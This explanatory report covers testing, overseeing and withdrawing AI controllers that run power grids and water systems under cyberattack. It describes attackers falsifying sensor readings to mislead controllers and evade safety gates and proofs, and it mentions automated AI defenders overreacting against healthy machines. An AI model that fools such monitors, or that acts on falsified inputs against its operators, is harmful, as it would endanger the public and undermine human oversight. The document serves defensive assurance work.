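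Human approval works best when people can find out something the controller doesn't know. For example, they might phone a neighbouring grid, send someone to look at a pump or ask whether a contractor is working on site. They can also recognise that an alarm has a harmless cause, which may be why people did less harm to healthy machines than the automated defenders in the cyber-range test. If a person sees only the same false readings as the controller, their approval adds little.

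Automatic fallback is better when operators don't have time to catch the mistake and take over. Fatigue doesn't affect it, and engineers can test its response in advance. But an attacker who learns what triggers the fallback can set it off, and SANS warns that automated shutdowns and indiscriminate isolation can stop production, damage equipment or create unsafe conditions.

For voltage collapse and sudden frequency drops, automatic fallback is the only realistic choice, even where the law requires human oversight of AI, because operators don't have time to step in. Relays or a simple backup controller can carry out the fallback. People still decide beforehand which customers to disconnect and under what conditions, and they can take over the slower work of restoring supply.

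In water dosing, a person can usually approve unusual changes, and a fixed rule can set the dose while they investigate. But a change that could hurt someone before anyone can respond, such as a dangerous rise in pressure, needs automatic protection.

Line overloads fall between the two, and the hardest decision there is what the system should do if the operator doesn't answer. Treating silence as refusal turns a correct proposal into a complacent failure when the operator is busy or distracted, but treating it as approval means the approval step stops blocking overreactions just when staff are overwhelmed. The earlier cost example suggests using different defaults for different actions. Redispatch was worth its cost when the chance of danger exceeded about 2%, so it could go ahead automatically at the last moment if the operator hasn't answered. Load shedding needed a 25% chance, so it should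 require much stronger evidence before it starts without an answer.

Utilities can divide decisions this way only if they know what their AI systems can do. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) describes another SANS survey, in which 26% of AI deployments in operation could send data or commands back to control systems. Respondents weren't sure about a further 26%. In Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), a survey sponsored by security vendors, only 11.9% of respondents had formally reviewed which AI decisions could directly affect their equipment, safety or ability to keep running.

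## What must operators show before and after they deploy such a system?

A utility that lets AI control its equipment should be able to explain why it expects the system to stay safe and what would make that expectation wrong. A good record in ordinary service isn't enough, because an attacker can create conditions that never arise in ordinary service. The utility also needs separate evidence that the controller acts when it should and that it holds back when it should.

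### Building an assurance argument

An assurance argument, also known as a safety case, consists of a claim, the evidence for it and the conditions under which the evidence supports it. For the power line with the 100 MW limit, it might look like this:

- Claim: when an attacker falsifies the line's flow readings, the controller fails to relieve a real overload in time in at most 1% of attacks, and orders a needless redispatch in at most 10%.
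- Evidence: a hazard analysis, simulated attacks, and tests of a separate temperature sensor on the line.
- Conditions: the attacker can't alter the temperature sensor, the network's layout matches the one in the tests, and nobody has changed the controller since.

The conditions are the easiest part to neglect. Suppose a contractor later connects the temperature sensor to the same communication link as the flow meters. An attacker who controls that link can now falsify both sets of readings, so the earlier test results no longer support the claim. A clerical error can have the same effect, as the faulty phase records did for Xia's gate.

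Each condition therefore needs a named person who checks it and can suspend the controller if it no longer holds.

### Finding the unsafe actions

Before writing tests, the operator must identify which actions could do harm. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI because an AI system can work exactly as trained and still cause a hazard. An analysis that looked only for broken parts would miss such cases.

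STPA has four steps. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, maps which people and components control which parts of the system, identifies unsafe control actions, and works out how each could happen.

For the example line, the loss is a power cut, and the hazard is that some line in the network carries more power than it safely can. The control action is redispatch, and the analyst asks how redispatching or failing to redispatch could lead to the hazard.

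| Question | Example | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is the action missing? | The line carries 108 MW but shows 85, and the controller orders nothing | Complacent |
| Is the action unneeded? | The line carries 85 MW but shows 108, and redispatch overloads a neighbouring line | Overreactive |
| Is it mistimed? | The controller orders redispatch after 10 minutes, when the control room had 8 | Complacent if late, often overreactive if early |
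| Does it last too long or stop too soon? | Redispatch continues for hours after demand has fallen, or ends while the line is still overloaded | Overreactive if too long, complacent if too short |

Each of the first two questions covers one of the two failures. The others cover cases that a count of missed and needless actions would leave out, such as a correct command that arrives too late.

The list of losses matters as much as the questions. A needless redispatch that wastes £40,000 without overloading anything doesn't lead to a power cut, so the analysis above would leave it out. To find such overreactions with STPA, an operator has to list wasted money as a loss.

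In the last step, the analyst looks for causes. Barrett and colleagues check each part of the control loop: the controller's decision method, its model of the process, the process itself, the sensors, the actuators and any delays. A missing redispatch could come from a falsified meter, poisoned training data, late readings, or a command that never reaches the power station. Each cause suggests a requirement, which for the falsified meter might be the temperature watchdog described earlier.

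Barrett and colleagues' framework covers a single controller in operation and leaves shared control by people and AI for later work. This gap matters for grids because people and AI will share control in many control rooms. The framework's worked example is an intelligence agency's chat-monitoring system, not infrastructure.

### Setting separate limits for the two failures

A short test plan for the example line could use four kinds of simulated attack, with 300 runs of each. The limits are illustrative.

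| Test | What the attacker does | What counts as a failure | Limit | Failures allowed in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden overload | Makes an overloaded line look normal | Too little relief, or relief ordered after the 8-minute deadline | 1% | 0 |
| Overload after false alarms | Causes a stream of false alarms, then hides nothing when a real overload occurs | Too little relief, or relief ordered after the 8-minute deadline | 1% | 0 |
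| False overload | Makes a normal line look overloaded | Any redispatch | 10% | 21 |
| False emergency | Makes load shedding look necessary | Any customer disconnected | 3% | 3 |

The limits start from the costs used earlier. A 1% chance of a £2 million miss costs £20,000 per attack on average. Needless redispatch costs £40,000 each time, so it would cost the same on average if half of all attacks caused it. But an attacker may be able to repeat a false alarm many times, and staff who see too many will stop responding, so the plan allows 10% instead of 50%. For load shedding, the extra cost of a miss was £1.5 million and a needless action cost £500,000, so a 1% chance of a miss and a 3% chance of a needless action both cost £15,000 on average.

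The last column allows for luck. If the controller's true miss rate were 1%, its chance of getting through 300 runs without a miss would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. The other entries use the same standard, so a controller that passes a test has a true failure rate below the limit with 95% confidence.

The limits are separate so that good results on one type of test can't hide failures on the other. A controller that never acts would pass both false-alarm tests, and one that always orders the maximum relief would pass both overload tests, but neither would pass all four. The operator should also run the controller without an attack to check that its defences haven't made it perform worse in normal operation.

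The 95% figure applies only to attacks like the ones in the runs. Xia's gate, for example, let through far more unsafe requests once the attacker adapted to it. The attack team should therefore be told fully how the controller works, design its attacks after the developers have finished it, and keep some attacks secret for later retests.

Operators need to test the AI beyond simulation. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian agencies that led the December 2025 principles for AI in OT, recommend starting on dedicated test equipment and moving to more realistic systems that include real control hardware. The AI should go into production for further testing only after it has performed well enough in non-production tests.

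### A shared framework for testing

Individual utilities would find it expensive to build all these tests themselves. AI4REALNET, a project with EU and Swiss funding, is developing a common set of tests for AI that helps run power grids, railways and air traffic. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress summary from the EU's research information service, describes an evaluation framework with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. Programs called perturbation agents imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures, and the framework measures how well the AI recovers. It also assesses the people who work with the AI, including their workload and how much they trust it.

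According to AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols*, the project will produce its results in two validation campaigns. The CORDIS summary, which covers the year to September 2025, reports general findings, such as that an agent trained to imitate good decisions outperformed agents trained by reinforcement learning. It gives no scores on the 62 indicators. The closest published figures come from Tjhay and colleagues, whose most damaging perturbation agent cut the controller's reward to less than 30% of normal.

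Many tests leave out recovery, which is a measure of resilience. But recovery can't distinguish complacent failures from overreactive ones by itself, because a grid may take a day to recover from either a missed overload or a needless disconnection. A utility that uses the framework would still need to record what the controller should have done in each scenario and compare it with what the controller did.

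The project's grid assistant, AINETUS, is now open source, so utilities can examine and test it. It can alert the operator when poor data make full autonomy unsafe, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, also lists a component meant to predict when the AI is about to fail. Either feature could help with complacency if the attacker has not falsified the data it relies on. Bessa, who coordinates the project, said in February that its partners planned to combine the parts in April on a virtual machine at RTE, the French transmission operator. The project runs until March 2027.

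### What can a proof establish?

Even thousands of tests cover only some of the situations a controller could face. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program or controller meets a written specification in every situation the specification covers.

The controller on the example line should order relief equal to the reported flow minus 100 MW, or nothing if the flow is below 100. Suppose engineers prove that a learned controller's order is always within 1 MW of this rule, for every reported flow from 0 to 150 MW. It follows that

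error in relief ≤ error in reading + 1 MW

If the meter is never wrong by more than 2 MW, the controller can order at most 3 MW too little or too much. A single proof limits both failures with certainty, which no number of tests could do.

But the guarantee depends on the meter reading. If an attacker makes 108 MW look like 85 MW, the 23 MW error is within the 24 MW that the proof allows. The controller then orders no relief when the line needs 8 MW, so the line overheats even though the proof is correct.

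Verification has a good record for the software around the controller. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, cites seL4, a verified operating system core that withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. A core like this could stop an attacker who has taken over one program from altering the safety gate next to it, but it would not correct a false reading that arrives through the proper channel.

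Proofs about the controller itself are harder. Ammann thinks it may be impractical to prove directly that a neural network running a power grid keeps the grid stable. Operators could instead have AI search for a certificate, such as the barrier function in Damare and colleagues' microgrid test. Finding a certificate can be very difficult, but a small, trusted program can check it with little computation, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

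The specification is another weak point. Ammann's example specification limits the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. A controller that never acts would meet it, because it adds no harm, but would miss every overload. To rule out both complacency and overreaction, the specification has to state when the controller must act as well as what it must not do.

Ammann also proposes checking during operation whether new observations fit the mathematical model behind the proof. This check could reveal a faulty sensor or an outdated grid model, but it could miss an attacker who keeps the false readings physically consistent, as in the three-meter example.

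### Why ARIA turned from infrastructure to cybersecurity

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It originally aimed to show that AI could run physical systems such as energy grids with mathematical safety guarantees. A successful demonstration would also have supported the broader argument that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper, a check that every action must pass.

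ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains why the agency cancelled its planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, and the programme had wrongly assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA decided that cybersecurity was the more urgent place to demonstrate its tools, and moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building general tools for proofs.

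These reasons are strategic, and ARIA does not report that verification failed on physical systems. It is letting the first-round projects finish, and the new plan keeps energy, water treatment and industrial control as later aims. The immediate effect for infrastructure operators is a delay, because the programme ends in late 2027 and its main demonstrations will now concern software. Better-verified software should make controllers harder to break into, but it won't show how to guarantee a controller's actions when its readings may be false.

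### What guidance and law require

The December 2025 principles are the most specific guidance on AI in OT, but they are voluntary. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend regular red teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would. Operators should set the fallback thresholds mentioned earlier and add AI failures and attacks to their incident response plans. The agencies say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

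The principles address the two failures separately, warning that false alarms can cause unnecessary downtime and that staff who rely on AI may miss a danger when the AI misses it. They tell operators to learn how often the system gives false positives and false negatives, and how the number of false positives compares with the number of real events. In the earlier cost example, there were 999 false alarms and 95 real ones.

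But the principles set no limit for either error. Their worked example, an AI system that predicts generator failures, lists premature replacement of equipment as the only risk of a wrong prediction. Its success measures are less downtime, lower maintenance costs and better equipment performance, none of which separately counts the failures the AI didn't predict.

More recent US guidance concentrates on access. According to ExecutiveGov, the National Security Agency has urged owners of defence-related OT to assume that attackers may already be inside the network and to continuously verify every user, device and communication.

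The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for infrastructure don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the duties for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new date won't move even if the standards are late again.

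High-risk systems in service before that date stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private utility could therefore keep an old controller outside the Act for years, and might hesitate to redesign it against new attacks if that would bring it under the Act.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft EU guidelines, gives three conditions for infrastructure AI to count as high-risk under the Act. The AI must be a safety component, it must help manage or operate certain kinds of infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply, and the operator must have official status as a critical entity. Because the third condition depends on the operator, the same controller could be high-risk at one utility but not at another.

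The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* show that "safety component" is a narrow category. They classify AI as high-risk if it looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns. They exclude AI that forecasts demand, because other systems handle safety, and AI that warns a control room about likely outages, because it is one precaution among several and a false warning would not itself cause an outage.

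That reasoning is stronger for overreaction than for complacency. A falsified demand forecast can leave a grid short of generation, and staff who rely on outage warnings may check less carefully when none arrives. The controller on the example line is more likely to count as high-risk, because it acts directly to prevent an overload. Its operator could still argue that the relay provides the safety function and the AI only improves efficiency.

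The Act requires high-risk systems to be tested against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and suitably protected against data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness, but doesn't prescribe a method of adversarial testing. Providers must report serious incidents, within two days if they cause a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A needless shutdown that staff reverse in ten minutes might not qualify, and neither might a missed overload that a relay contains, though both would be valuable warnings to other operators.

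IEC 62443, the main family of international standards for industrial cybersecurity, predates the current use of AI in control. It divides a plant into zones, restricts the connections between them, and sets security levels according to the skill and resources of the expected attacker. Suppliers that follow it must try to break into their own products, which is called penetration testing. A control system must also be able to move its outputs to a preset state if an attack prevents normal operation. A misled controller would probably not trigger that fallback, because its equipment is working normally.

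Grid rules focus on networks and recovery. NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards for North America require operators to assess vulnerabilities, have recovery plans and report serious cyber incidents within an hour of identifying them. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers energy and drinking water, requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours.

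| Rule | Adversarial testing | Fallback | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 principles (voluntary) | Recommends red teaming | Recommends thresholds for returning to non-AI control | Recommends response plans and voluntary sharing |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Requires protection against AI-specific attacks, but no set test | Suggests backup or fail-safe plans | Requires reports of serious incidents |
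| IEC 62443 (binding only through law or contract) | Requires penetration testing by suppliers | Requires a preset safe output | Covers incident handling, with no legal duty to report |
| NERC security standards | Require vulnerability assessments | Require recovery plans | Require reports within an hour |
| NIS2 | Requires checks that security measures work | Requires continuity plans | Requires an early warning within 24 hours |

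None of them sets separate limits for missed and needless actions by an AI controller under attack. The nearest precedent is PRC-004, a NERC standard for protective relays. It classifies failures to trip, slow trips and unnecessary trips as misoperations, which equipment owners must investigate and correct. A regulator could apply the same categories to AI controllers.

### Monitoring the controller in service

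Once a controller is running, missed dangers are much harder to count than needless actions, because they leave no command in the log. In the earlier cost example, the detector gave no alarm at about 98,900 of the year's 100,000 checks, and only five of those were missed dangers. If staff reviewed a random 1,000 of them, they would expect to find

1,000 × 5 / 98,900 ≈ 0.05 missed dangers

so they would probably find none. Even if an attack had cut detection to 50%, the sample would contain only about one missed danger for every two such reviews.

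A better method is to review the times when a miss was most likely, such as the hottest hours recorded by the line's separate temperature sensor. The operator can also test whether the controller has stopped responding to a known danger by feeding simulated overloads to a copy that is not connected to the equipment.

Operators have to keep records good enough for an investigation. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. Investigators could then tell whether the AI or an employee gave a command. The operator should store these logs where an attacker who has reached the controller can't alter them.

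Under the principles, suppliers that learn their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action should tell their customers. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to maintain a system and a plan for monitoring them after sale. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin.

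### Retesting after updates

An update that fixes one failure can introduce the other. If developers retrain a controller because it missed an overload, it may start to redispatch when the line is safe. The operator should repeat all four attack tests after each update, including those for the failure the update wasn't meant to change.

Operators have reason to retest even when the controller has not changed. A new power line changes which readings are consistent with one another, a new sensor may share a link with an old one, and a new kind of attack may defeat a defence that worked before. VSL, the Dutch national measurement institute, is developing tests for AI that forecasts overloads in local electricity networks, and has found that one-off software verification is not enough.

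When a language model operates the system, its supplier may replace it with little notice, and the new version can behave very differently, as in Habdank's life-support test. A utility's contract can require the supplier to keep the old model available until the new one has passed testing. Meanwhile, the new version can run alongside the old one, receiving the same data but unable to send commands.

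### Taking the controller out of service

The operator should decide in advance what would lead it to withdraw the controller, because staff will be under pressure to keep the controller running during an incident. One confirmed miss under attack might be enough to suspend the controller on the example line. The operator might also set a weekly limit on needless redispatches and suspend the controller if it exceeds the limit.

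To withdraw the model, staff need to switch it off, revoke its access to equipment, cancel any commands still waiting to take effect, and find out which other systems use its output. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend keeping an inventory of the AI's components and everything that relies on them, which makes the last task much quicker. The operator should also preserve the model, its settings and its recent inputs, because reinstalling a clean copy could destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

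An attacker could get the controller withdrawn by provoking needless redispatches until they exceed the weekly limit. The utility would then be back on a fixed rule or manual control, and the attacker could strike while the grid is harder to run. The fallback therefore has to pass the same hidden-overload and false-overload tests as the controller it replaces.
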